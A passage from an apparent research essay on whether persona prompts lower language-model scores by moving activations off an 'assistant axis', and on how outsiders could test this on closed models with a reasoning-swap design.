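Losses that many personas share might come from leaving the assistant character, regardless of which persona replaces it. Researchers could test this by measuring how far each persona moves the activations along the assistant axis and checking whether scores fall as that distance grows. They could also steer a model as far from the assistant as introversion moves it, without aiming for any particular trait. If that lowered the score as much as introversion did, little of the loss would be due to introversion itself.

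A model from before assistant training wouldn't provide a persona-free baseline. It predicts how a text will continue, so its answers depend on what kind of author the text suggests. For example, a maths problem laid out like a textbook suggests a competent author. Lu and colleagues also found that roles in Gemma differ along nearly the same main directions before and after assistant training, so the differences between characters seem to come largely from the original training text.

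### What outsiders can test on closed models

Steering requires access to a model's activations. Anyone with the right hardware can get this for open-weight models, but outsiders can generally only prompt closed models. The evidence on steered personality therefore comes from open-weight models, most with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Even Lu and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, used Gemma, Qwen and Llama.

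The swap design is also difficult to use on closed models because it needs the full text of the reasoning, which developers may hide. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), the researchers had no access to Claude Opus 4.6's original reasoning. At low and medium reasoning effort, its output was always exactly ten tokens long, including hidden reasoning, which led them to suspect that it was answering without any real reasoning.

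An outsider can approximate the swap with a closed model by asking it to show its working in the reply, then pasting that working into a new conversation without the persona. The swap could miss part of what led to the answer, because the model may have done hidden reasoning before writing the visible working. The model may also rely on the pasted text more or less than on its own working, because the text arrives as part of the user's message. To measure that difference, the outsider can paste the ordinary working into a new conversation too and check whether the score stays at 70.
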